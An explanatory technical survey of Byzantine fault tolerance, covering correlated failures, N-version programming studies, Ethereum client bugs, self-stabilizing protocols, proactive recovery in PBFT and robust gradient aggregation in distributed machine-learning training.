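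Driscoll favours the stronger model anyway, for a reason similar to that of SIFT's designers. Safety-critical systems usually have to fail less than once in 10 million to 1 billion hours, while a designer halfway through a career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Even the lower target is over 2,000 times longer than that, so a designer never having seen a certain kind of failure is weak evidence that it won't happen. Published reports don't fill the gap, because companies dislike admitting failures and journals rarely have room for a paper about a single one. One failure that did come to light is unlikely to have been on any list of expected faults. A bus driver, the component that puts signals on the wire, overheated and began to amplify its own output, producing a clean 1 MHz square wave even though its output was switched off and its input was constant.

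This argument is much weaker for a service that can tolerate an outage. Lianza and Snook think that a simple protocol with a rare, known weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to implement and debug. Their own outage supports this view, since the switch recovered in six minutes and a bug in the recovery software accounted for most of the remaining six and a half hours.

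## What if too many nodes fail at once, or all for the same reason?

In each case above, the trouble began with one faulty component. But a bug in software that every node runs can make all the nodes faulty at once. Whether a Byzantine protocol covers such an event depends on two claims that people often confuse.

A Byzantine agreement protocol is proven to keep the correct nodes in agreement if at most f nodes are faulty. The proof holds even if one adversary controls all the faulty nodes, so the faults don't have to be independent. They may share a cause, a password or a plan. But the operator has to judge that no more than f nodes will be faulty, and independence matters to that judgement because it makes many simultaneous faults unlikely.

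### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose each of four nodes is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that none is faulty is 0.99⁴, or about 0.9606. The chance that exactly one is faulty is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or about 0.0388. That leaves a chance of about 0.0006 that two or more are faulty, which is more than four nodes can tolerate.

If a common cause, such as a bad software update, also has a 0.001 probability of making all the nodes faulty at once, the chance of too many faults rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0006, or about 0.16%.

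| Nodes | f | Chance of more than f faults, independent | Chance with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.10% |

If nodes fail independently, increasing their number from four to ten makes it about 300 times less likely that too many will fail. If a common cause can also make them all fail together, the same increase reduces the risk less than twofold, and adding more nodes can't bring it below 0.1%.

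*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calculates that PBFT is safe and live with probability 99.94% on four nodes and 99.997% on seven. These figures match the independent column. The paper argues that designers should state guarantees as probabilities, because the number of faults can always exceed f.

The calculation also shows an advantage of five nodes over four that f does not capture, since both tolerate only one fault. With five nodes, PBFT uses quorums of four, and any two of these share at least three nodes. Conflicting decisions therefore require three faulty nodes, which makes them about 60 times less likely than with four nodes. However, two silent nodes still stop the system, and this is 1.67 times as likely with five nodes as with four. Five nodes are also less likely to reach conflicting decisions than seven with quorums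 of five, where three faulty nodes are also enough to break agreement but there are 35 ways to pick them instead of ten.

These figures assume that nodes fail independently, and Frank and colleagues call modelling correlated failures an open challenge. They note that disks sharing vibration or temperature fail in similar ways, that software faults cluster around updates, and that a flaw in one type of trusted hardware exposes every machine that uses it. Such a flaw matters for protocols that rely on trusted hardware to run with 2f + 1 replicas.

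Replication can itself make nodes fail together. As muratbuffalo points out, a bug is likely to appear in all the replicas at once because they process the same requests from the same state. The service stops if the bug causes a crash. If it causes a wrong answer, the client accepts that answer because every replica sends the same one.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

An obvious remedy is to have different people write their own versions of the program and let the versions vote, which is known as N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to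 launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

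The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

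They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss shared misunderstandings. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by theory that assumes versions fail independently, but not that it is useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

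The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any rate published from the UCLA experiments. The critics also pointed to their own flight-control study, in which six teams used six languages and only one pair of identical faults was among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting similar faults is not enough, because quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, which is when voting fails. They also said the study's 64-page specification dictated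 the algorithms, so the programs hardly differed in design. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives the critics some support. Later experiments with stricter processes produced fewer shared faults, and the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case because it contains many OR operations. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several conditions holds, and two programs each miscalculate one condition in 1% of cases, independently. The mistake changes the output only when all the other conditions are false, say in 10% of cases. Each program then gives the wrong output in 0.1% of cases, so if these failures were independent, both programs would be wrong once in a million cases. Both are actually wrong ten times in a million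 (10% × 1% × 1%), because the same inputs expose both mistakes.

Voting still helps when programs' failures are correlated, but much less than it would if they were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), using Knight and Leveson's data, that a majority vote among three programs fails on average about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the gain would have been about 640-fold. Bishop reports average gains of 4-fold in the NASA experiment and about 13-fold in a later flight-control experiment. Littlewood and colleagues also found that the gain can rise or fall as the individual programs improve, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether three ordinary programs will beat one very good one.

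Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Since one program caused more than half of all the failures, much of that gain probably came from outvoting it.

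### Spreading programs over replicas

Running different programs on the replicas protects a service only if no program runs on more than f of them. A service with 3f + 1 replicas therefore needs at least four programs, because with only three, at least one would run on f + 1 or more replicas. With seven replicas and three programs, for example, some program runs on at least three replicas, which is more than the f = 2 allowed.

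Writing four programs is expensive, but several independent ones may already exist for a common service such as a file system or a database. They still have to give identical answers. Two file systems may list the same directory in different orders or give a new file different record numbers, which would make healthy replicas look faulty in a vote. Each replica therefore needs a layer of code that translates its program's behaviour into a common form. This layer should be small, because a bug in code that all the replicas share could make them all fail at once.

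### Listing which nodes may fail together

A single limit f on the number of faulty nodes treats all groups of the same size alike, even if some are much more likely to fail together. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) instead lists the sets of nodes that may fail in one run. In its example with four nodes, any node may fail alone, but only nodes 3 and 4 may fail together. Those two might run the same program, for instance.

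In the settings where the bound of 3f + 1 applies, no protocol can guarantee consensus for these four nodes. If one existed, three generals could each simulate one of the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, which together cover the whole system, and reach consensus despite one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out consensus in any system where three sets on the list together include every node.

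Adding a node 5 that can only fail alone removes this obstacle, because three sets now cover at most four of the five nodes. A quorum is all the nodes outside one of the listed sets, such as {1, 2, 5} or {2, 3, 4, 5}. These two quorums share nodes 2 and 5, which never fail together, so at least one shared node is correct. A protocol that limited only the number of faults would have to set f = 2 and use seven nodes.

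The list still depends on a judgement about which nodes could fail together. If one bug could affect all five nodes, the set of all five belongs on the list, and no protocol can help.

### Bugs in Ethereum's client software

Ethereum has several independently written versions of its validator software, known as clients. Votes are weighted by stake, so the harm a faulty client can do depends on how much stake relies on it. If a client used by more than a third of the stake crashes, the remaining validators cannot form a two-thirds quorum, and blocks stop becoming final. A bug in a client used by more than two thirds of the stake is more dangerous because it could finalize an invalid chain, and the client's users could lose their entire stake in penalties, according to Basis Desk's *Why Client Diversity Matters in Ethereum Staking* (2026), an AI-generated explainer.

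A recently patched bug shows how many nodes could fail at once. BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* reports that the Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to find a flaw in gossipsub, the protocol that carries messages between nodes. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash validators remotely, and crashing enough of them would have stalled finality.

CoinTurk's *Ethereum istemcisinde Gloas çatalını etkileyen açık için yama yayımlandı* describes a bug in one unnamed client. The client kept a single table of validators' public keys and assumed that every competing version of the chain would number the validators the same way. Around a planned upgrade called Gloas, an attacker could have created a side chain that gave a validator's number to a different key. Affected nodes would then have rejected the real validator's signatures and could have split from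 the network. The attack also requires another validator to be penalized at the right moment, so this failure is unlikely to happen by accident. Neither outlet reports an outage from these bugs.

### Recovering when too much stake is offline

PBFT waits indefinitely if more than f replicas stay silent, whereas Ethereum gradually removes the silent validators' votes. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Inactivity Leak* (2026), also AI-generated, this starts after four consecutive epochs (voting periods) without finality. The protocol then burns the offline validators' stake at an increasing rate until the active validators again hold two thirds of what remains. If validators with 40% of the stake go offline, the other 60% becomes a two-thirds majority once the offline stake has shrunk to 30% of the original total, so the offline validators lose a quarter of their stake.

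This restores liveness at some risk to safety. If a network failure splits the validators into two halves that cannot communicate, each half sees the other as offline. If the split lasts long enough, each half can burn the other's stake on its own copy of the chain, and the two halves can finalize different blocks.

### Proving who broke the rules

With more than f Byzantine nodes, a protocol can no longer guarantee agreement, but it may still provide evidence of which nodes broke agreement. Protocols with this property are called accountable. Slashing in proof-of-stake systems depends on it, because a validator's signatures on two conflicting blocks prove that it misbehaved.

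The evidence is less obvious when the leader changes between two conflicting decisions. For example, PBFT with four replicas tolerates only one faulty replica, but R0 and R1 might both be faulty.

1. In view 0, R0 and R1 help R2 commit request X as number 1. R3 hears nothing.
2. In the change to view 1, R0 and R1 send view-change messages that leave out their certificates for X. R1, the new primary, uses these two messages and one from R3, and ignores R2.
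3. R1 proposes Y as number 1, and R3 commits it with the help of R0 and R1.

R2 and R3 have now executed different requests. By comparing their records, they can prove that both R0 and R1 broke the protocol. R2 holds signed commit messages for X from R0 and R1, and R3 holds their signed view-change messages, which show no certificate for X. A correct replica that had sent a commit for X would have included the certificate in its view-change message. A vote for Y in view 1 would not be enough evidence by itself, because a correct replica that had not prepared X could have cast it.

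This works only if the replicas sign these messages and keep them, since message authentication codes cannot prove to a third party who sent a message. Frank and colleagues cite earlier work on consistency and accountability when there are more than f but fewer than 2f faults.

Accountability can deter people who have something to lose, such as a validator's stake, but it does not prevent bugs. If a shared bug makes nodes sign contradictory votes, the evidence identifies the nodes that need repair, though their operators may have done nothing wrong. If the bug makes every replica compute the same wrong answer, the votes all match, so no contradiction reveals the fault.

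## Can a system recover from an arbitrarily corrupted state?

If more than f nodes are faulty even for a few minutes, a Byzantine protocol guarantees nothing afterwards. Suppose such an episode leaves two PBFT replicas with an account balance of 20 and the other two with 50. Even if all four follow the protocol from then on, their balances will still differ, because a checkpoint needs three matching digests and each balance has only two.

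Self-stabilization is the ability to return to correct behaviour from any state without outside help. A Byzantine-tolerant system can cope with nodes that stay faulty forever, but only a limited number of them. A self-stabilizing system can recover even after a fault scrambles the memory of every node at once, provided the fault is transient, meaning that it ends.

The idea comes from Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*. He called the states in which a system behaves as intended its legitimate states. A self-stabilizing system has two properties:

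- Closure: every possible step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.
- Convergence: from any state at all, the system reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of steps.

A designer could satisfy both requirements by declaring every state legitimate, but Dijkstra considered that trivial. He wrote that whether any nontrivial self-stabilizing system could exist had been an open question for more than a year.

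### Dijkstra's ring

Suppose N + 1 machines, numbered 0 to N, are arranged in a ring and share a printer that only one may use at a time. The right to use it is now usually called a token, though no object or message passes around the ring. Each machine stores a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N, and compares it with its left-hand neighbour's number to find out whether it has the token. The left-hand neighbour of machine 0 is machine N.

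- Machine 0 has the token if its number equals its neighbour's. To pass the token on, it adds 1 to its own number, returning to 0 after K − 1.
- Any other machine has the token if its number differs from its neighbour's. To pass the token on, it copies the neighbour's number.

The legitimate states are those with exactly one token. If four machines all store 3, for example, only machine 0 has a token. It changes its value to 0, which gives machine 1 the token, and so on around the ring.

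Let K be 4, and suppose a power surge leaves the four machines with the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 2. Every machine then has a token. The machines move one at a time, in any order, even the one that delays recovery the most. The table shows one possible order.

| Move | Numbers of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted start | 2, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies 0 | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1 and 3 |
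| Machine 0 adds 1 | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies 3 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |

After three moves a single token is left, and it then travels around the ring as it should.

The same happens from any starting state. Some machine can always move, because if machines 1 to 3 have no token, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 has a token. The number of tokens never rises, since a machine that moves loses its token and can create at most one, at its right-hand neighbour. Machine 0 also keeps moving. If it did not, its number would spread along the ring until all four numbers were equal, and it would then be the only machine able to move.

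Because K is greater than N, at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from machines 1 to 3, which store at most three. In the corrupted start above, the missing number is 1. Machine 0 counts upwards and must eventually reach 1. The others only copy, so none of them can store a 1 before machine 0 does. Machine 0 then cannot move again until machine 3 also stores 1, and a 1 can reach machine 3 only through machines 1 and 2. By that time all four store 1, and machine 0 has the only token.

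Dijkstra at first left out the proofs, then published *A belated proof of self-stabilization* in 1986. He said the crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical. If machine 0 also used the copying rule, all four numbers in the ring could become equal, leaving no token, and no machine could ever move again.

### The ARPANET collapse of October 1980

The ARPANET was not self-stabilizing, and this kept it down for several hours on 27 October 1980. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) reconstructs what happened. At least once a minute, each of the network's switching computers, called IMPs, sent out a routing update that listed the neighbours it could reach and the delay on each line. The other IMPs passed the update on. Updates carried sequence numbers from 0 to 63, after which the numbering restarted at 0.

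An IMP accepted and forwarded an update only if it was later than the last one from the same source. If two updates' sequence numbers differed by 32 or less, the higher one counted as later. If they differed by more, the lower one counted as later, because the numbering had presumably wrapped around.

On that day, three updates from IMP 50 were in circulation at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 40 was later than 8, 44 was later than 40, and 8 was later than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36. Each IMP therefore kept replacing the update it had accepted last with another, and forwarded each replacement to all its neighbours. This took so much processing time and memory that the IMPs could no longer exchange the short messages that showed their lines were working, so they declared the lines down.

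The three updates were identical except for their numbers, which in binary are 001000, 101000 and 101100. Rosen concluded that there had been only one update, number 44, which lost one bit to become 40 and then another to become 8. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the outage, and its neighbour, IMP 29, was dropping bits. Updates carried a checksum, but an IMP resending an update rebuilt it from tables in its memory, which no checksum covered.

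IMP 50 was off the network throughout the outage, but its updates kept circulating among IMPs whose routing program was working correctly. Engineers restarted several IMPs, and each worked well until they reconnected it and its neighbours sent it the same three updates. Restarting every IMP at the same time would have cleared the problem instantly. Instead, the engineers told the IMPs to ignore all updates from IMP 50. They found this remedy within an hour but needed several more hours to apply it, because they controlled the IMPs through the network that had failed.

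Afterwards they changed "32 or less" in the rule to "less than 32". An update numbered 40 no longer counted as later than 8, which broke that cycle. But updates numbered 10, 30 and 50 would still replace one another forever, because the gaps are 20, 20 and 40. Rosen warned that related problems might arise, and he wanted an automatic alarm that would stop an IMP when one process used too many resources.

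Later designs removed the cycle itself. Lauck, Perlman and Varghese (1992), in *Reliable broadcast of information in a wide area network*, a patent, describe routing packets with two safeguards:

- Sequence numbers never wrap around, so a higher number is always newer and no set of packets can replace one another in a circle.
- Each packet carries the time remaining before it expires, so packets from a router that has left the network eventually disappear.

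If sequence numbers never wrap, a corrupted packet with a high number can block newer ones. Suppose a router's last packet was number 500, and a corrupted copy numbered 900 is now in circulation. The other routers would reject the router's next packet, number 501, as old. To fix this, a neighbour that receives an old packet sends back the higher-numbered one it holds. The router then sees 900 and issues number 901, which replaces the corrupted copy everywhere. *Routing architecture* (Perlman, Callon and Shand, 1993) describes how packets spread in IS-IS, a routing protocol that became an international standard, as self-stabilizing.

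This recovery depends on the malfunctioning router no longer interfering, but a Byzantine router may never stop. Perlman addressed this harder case in her thesis, *Network Layer Protocols with Byzantine Robustness*.

### What self-stabilization does not guarantee

Safety can fail while the system recovers. In the corrupted ring, all four machines may use the printer at once and spoil a few pages. But a bank that pays out the same money twice during recovery cannot undo the payment by returning to a legitimate state.

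The nodes also cannot tell when recovery is complete. In the table, machine 1 sees a neighbour with a different number both at the corrupted start, when there are four tokens, and after the third move, when there is one. Adding a variable that records "recovery complete" doesn't help, because the fault may have set it. A self-stabilizing protocol can also never finish, because if nodes could stop, a fault could leave every node stopped with a wrong result.

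The legitimate state a system recovers to may differ from the one it was in before the fault. The token can end up anywhere in the ring, and a set of clocks can agree on a time that is three hours wrong. For many purposes a common time is enough. But if a fault has scrambled every copy of an account balance, no protocol can recover the balance. Self-stabilization therefore suits information that nodes can measure or choose again, such as routes, turns and round numbers.

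Finally, the program and its constants must survive. Corruption may change any variable, but machine 0 still has to run its own rule. Daliot, Dolev and Parnas's *Linear-time Self-stabilizing Byzantine Clock Synchronization* assumes that faults do not alter n, f or the planned interval between synchronizations. In practice a designer has to keep the program and constants in memory that faults and intruders cannot change.

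### Recovering while some nodes stay Byzantine

One Byzantine machine is enough to keep Dijkstra's ring from ever settling. If machine 2 keeps changing its number at random, it keeps creating new tokens at machine 3. Conversely, Byzantine clock synchronization algorithms usually assume that the clocks start close together, and may never recover if they don't. In a doctoral thesis on tolerating Byzantine faults while recovering from an arbitrary state, Hoch distinguishes between external errors, which a node receives from Byzantine neighbours, and internal errors, which are in its own memory. An algorithm for this problem has to cope with both kinds of error at once.

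The standard test case is clock synchronization. For a while, any number of nodes may misbehave and the network may lose or delay every message. Eventually messages again arrive within a known time d, and at least n − f nodes are correct, with n ≥ 3f + 1. Whatever their initial readings, the correct nodes must then bring their clocks close together and keep them there while up to f nodes continue to misbehave.

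Transient and Byzantine faults are each much easier to handle alone. If faults are only transient, all nodes can follow a designated leader, as Lenzen and Rybicki (2017) point out in *Self-stabilising Byzantine Clock Synchronisation is Almost as Easy as Consensus*, but this fails if the leader may be Byzantine. According to Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch, in *Fast Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Tolerant Digital Clock Synchronization*, researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could handle both fault types together. Dolev and Welch disproved this with a randomized algorithm, but its expected recovery time grew exponentially with f.

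The obvious approach is for the nodes to run Byzantine consensus on what time it is. But they must start the consensus protocol at about the same moment, and normally they would use synchronized clocks to do that. Daliot and colleagues avoid the circle with a separate mechanism that makes all correct nodes produce a pulse at nearly the same moment, whatever their clocks read. The pulse mechanism measures intervals with each node's hardware timer and ignores the clock values. At each pulse, a node does the following:

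1. It sets its clock to the value agreed for this pulse.
2. It waits long enough for every other correct node to have pulsed too, and discards messages left over from earlier attempts.
3. It runs Byzantine consensus on the clock value for the next pulse.
4. It corrects its clock by the difference between the agreed value and the one it proposed.

Suppose three correct nodes expect the next pulse at 5, 42 and 900, and a fourth node is Byzantine. Once the pulses coincide, consensus gives all three the same value, so their clocks agree (convergence). At the next pulse they all propose the same value, and the validity condition requires them to keep it whatever the fourth node sends, so their clocks stay in agreement (closure).

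Correct clocks end up at most 11d apart, or 3d in a variant of the scheme, where d is the longest time a message can take. If d is 10 milliseconds, these limits are 110 and 30 milliseconds. Recovery takes a number of communication rounds proportional to the number of nodes that are actually faulty.

Lenzen and Rybicki reduced the overhead further with a recursive construction in which each node takes part in about log f consensus runs instead of one per node. Their deterministic algorithm still takes time proportional to f to recover, but each node broadcasts on the order of log f bits per unit of time, compared with f log f for the best earlier deterministic method. With randomization and private channels between nodes, recovery takes time on the order of log f with high probability, and the algorithm still tolerates any f below n/3.

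These results assume that every node can send messages directly to every other and that delays have a bound. Without such conditions, it can be impossible for an algorithm to both tolerate Byzantine nodes and recover from an arbitrarily corrupted state. In *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Asynchronous Unison*, Dubois, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues found that no algorithm with both properties can keep counters in step across nodes that share memory with their neighbours if some node has more than two neighbours.

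### Why deterministic recovery takes time proportional to f

Clocks that start close together can stay approximately synchronized using corrections whose duration doesn't depend on f. Researchers had wondered for over two decades whether self-stabilizing clocks could also recover that fast. *Self-stabilising approximate clock synchronisation requires linear time* (Rybicki, 2026) proves that deterministic ones cannot. The proof holds even if faulty nodes can only crash, hardware clocks run at exactly the same speed, and message delays have a known bound. The result also covers Byzantine faults, because a Byzantine node can imitate a crash.

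The simplest version concerns nodes that count rounds and must all show exactly the same number. Suppose some deterministic protocol always recovers within f rounds, and consider every run of f rounds, from any starting state, with at most one crash per round. All correct nodes in a run must end on the same number. Rybicki uses a known topological result to link any two of these runs by a chain. For each pair of neighboring runs in the chain, some correct node cannot tell the two apart, so all the runs must end on the same number. But in a self-stabilizing system, every state the system passes through is also a possible starting state. A run that starts later must therefore end on that number too, so the counter would never advance.

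If the counters may differ slightly, small differences can add up along a chain, so the proof requires a stronger topological result that uses runs with up to two crashes per round. With f crashes, it therefore covers only f/2 rounds. For f = 10, no deterministic protocol can bring the counters into approximate agreement within 5 rounds or exact agreement within 10. For synchronized pulses, the bound is f/2 minus twice the permitted difference, measured in rounds.

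Rybicki also gives a protocol for crash faults that comes close to the bound. At least one of the first f/2 + 1 rounds has at most one crash, because two crashes in every round would add up to more than f. In that round the nodes receive at most two different sets of messages, so their outputs are close enough to bring together quickly. The bound does not apply to randomized algorithms, so Lenzen and Rybicki's randomized algorithm can recover in logarithmic time.

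### Faults that move from node to node

Models of transient and permanent faults don't cover an attacker who breaks into one machine after another. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced a model of such an attacker, now known as the mobile adversary, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. Infections spread through the network like a virus, and at most a constant fraction of the machines is infected in any one round, but over time every machine may be. The mobile adversary can leave one node and take another, whereas an adaptive adversary, which chooses its victims during the run, can corrupt at most f nodes in total.

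PBFT without recovery has no protection against faults that accumulate over time. A group of four replicas can tolerate only one fault. If an intruder takes over one replica in January and another in February, two are faulty by March unless someone has noticed and repaired the first.

Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, extended PBFT so that the limit f applies to a short window of time instead of the system's lifetime. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that administrators can detect infected machines as fast as the infection spreads. Castro and Liskov do not rely on detection, because a compromised replica may behave perfectly until the attacker has enough of them. Each replica instead reboots at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong with it:

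1. A watchdog timer that an intruder cannot reset remotely interrupts the replica. A small program in read-only memory saves the replica's state to disk and reboots it with clean code from a write-protected disk.
2. The replica changes the keys that others use to authenticate messages to it. A secure chip signs the announcement without ever revealing the private key, so an intruder cannot have copied it.
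3. The replica asks the others how far they have got and discards any log entries with sequence numbers higher than their answers justify.
4. It sends a recovery request, which the replicas order like any client's request. When they execute it, they change their own keys too, because the intruder may have learned them.
5. It compares digests of its data with the others' and fetches whatever is corrupt or out of date.

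The replica keeps its saved state because it may have been healthy all along. If it wiped its memory while another replica was faulty, the reboot itself would cause one fault too many. At most f replicas recover at once.

The new keys also stop votes from intrusions at different times from counting toward the same quorum. Suppose the January intruder made R1 send a vote for request Y, and the February intruder made R2 do the same. If R3 kept both votes and added its own, it would have a quorum of three with only one correct member, although no more than one replica was faulty at any time. Replicas therefore reject messages authenticated with old keys, so all the votes in a quorum date from roughly the same period.

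The window is twice the interval between key changes plus the time from when a replica becomes faulty until it recovers. Castro and Liskov measured recovery on four replicas that ran a file system under the Andrew benchmark, with new keys every 15 seconds. The table leaves out steps that took less than a second.

| | 205 MB file system | 1 GB file system |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the state | 2.8 s | 6.3 s |
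| Rebooting | 30 s | 30 s |
| Checking and fetching data | 9.3 s | 107 s |
| Total recovery time | 43 s | 144 s |
| Interval between reboots of a replica | 3.5 min | 10 min |
| Window | 4 min | 10.5 min |

Four replicas recovering one after another need about 170 seconds in the smaller test, so the 3.5-minute interval leaves some room for delays. With a one-second reboot, the window shrank to 1.5 minutes. Castro and Liskov report that even a small window has little effect on response times. However, they simulated the reboots by making replicas sleep, and simulated the secure chip, read-only memory and watchdog in software. The timings therefore measure the protocol's overhead but do not test whether an intruder could defeat the hardware.

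An attacker who can delay messages can prolong recovery, which lengthens the window of vulnerability. Replicas can time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator to slow ones, but adding recovery still makes PBFT's safety depend partly on timing. Castro and Liskov consider this unavoidable because faulty replicas can destroy the service's data, so the protocol has to limit how many fail before recovery completes.

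Clean code may still contain the security flaw that let the attacker in. Rebooting helps against attacks that take longer than the window of vulnerability and against bugs that build up over time, such as memory leaks. But an attacker with a working exploit can take over all four replicas within seconds. Castro and Liskov suggest randomizing the software at each reboot, so that an attacker has to find a way in again every time.

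With more than f faults in a window, recovery can spread the damage. If a shared bug corrupts the data of three of the four replicas in the same way, the fourth finds at its next reboot that its digests differ from the others' and replaces the last good copy with the corrupted data.

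## How does distributed machine-learning training cope with Byzantine workers?

Replicas of a service all do the same work, so the system can compare their results by voting. But distributed machine-learning training divides the work among nodes, so even correct nodes send different answers.

A model is defined by a long list of numbers called parameters. In a common arrangement, a server sends the current parameters to n workers. Each worker uses its own sample of the data to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the model makes smaller errors. The server averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the average direction, and starts the next round.

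Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, explain why state machine replication doesn't suit distributed training. If every worker processed the same data, having many workers would be pointless. If the workers only voted on a proposed update, they could not tell whether its proposer had computed it from real data. Blanchard and colleagues therefore change only how the server combines the gradients. They assume that the server is reliable, and suggest replicating it if it is not.

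### One worker can choose the average

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters. Workers A to D are honest (the usual word for correct in this field) and send the server (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Their average is (2, 2.75). Worker E is Byzantine, knows what the others sent, and wants the server to use (−10, −10).

For the average of five vectors to be (−10, −10), their sum must be (−50, −50). The honest vectors add up to (8, 11), so E sends (−58, −61). The same calculation works for any target, any number of workers, and any weighted average in which E's weight isn't zero.

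### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Two simple replacements for the average treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, the first parameter has the values −58, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The median is 2, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67.

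Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, instead selects one whole vector. Each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score includes the distances to the two nearest neighbours.

| Worker | Vector | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
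| A | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| B | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, 3) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| D | (3, 4) | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| E | (−58, −61) | 7,450 and 7,569 | 15,019 |

Krum selects B's vector, (2, 2). The median is also (2, 2), and the trimmed mean is (1.67, 2.33). All three are close to the honest workers' average, but none equals it.

Krum ignores distant vectors because two faulty workers could otherwise cooperate to get a bad vector chosen. Suppose a rule picked the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and five honest workers sent the single numbers 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. If one faulty worker sends 700 and the other sends 117.5, the rule picks 117.5, because it is the average of all seven numbers and the average always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum with f = 2 compares each number with only its three nearest neighbours and picks a 1.

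Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of workers and f the number of Byzantine ones, so tolerating one fault takes five workers and tolerating two takes seven. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that counting one more neighbour when scoring each vector reduces the requirement to n > 2f. Approximate agreement without a reliable server needs more than 3f nodes, but fewer are enough here because a single server receives every vector.

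The proof also requires the honest gradients to be fairly similar. With five workers and one fault, the true gradient must be over 4.2 times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. In the example the ratio is about 3, so the guarantee doesn't apply even though Krum did well. Workers can reduce their error by using more data per round.

### A limit on the damage

In consensus, the votes in a quorum match exactly, and up to f faulty nodes cannot make two correct nodes decide differently. In training, honest gradients rarely match, so no rule can reliably identify the faulty ones. If E knows that the server uses Krum, it can send (1.5, 2), halfway between A and B. This vector has the lowest score of the five, 0.5, so Krum selects it. But to be selected, it had to be close to the honest vectors, so it is only 0.9 from the honest average.

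A robust aggregation rule therefore limits the damage from faulty workers but does not eliminate it. The limit is expressed as a coefficient κ (kappa): the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest workers' vectors is at most κ times the average squared distance of those vectors from their average. This must hold for every possible set of vectors and every choice of at most f faulty workers.

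### Small shifts that add up

Limiting the damage per round may not be enough if training takes thousands of rounds. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that faulty workers can do serious harm by sending values that look normal. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from its own workers' data, and all its workers then report the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation.

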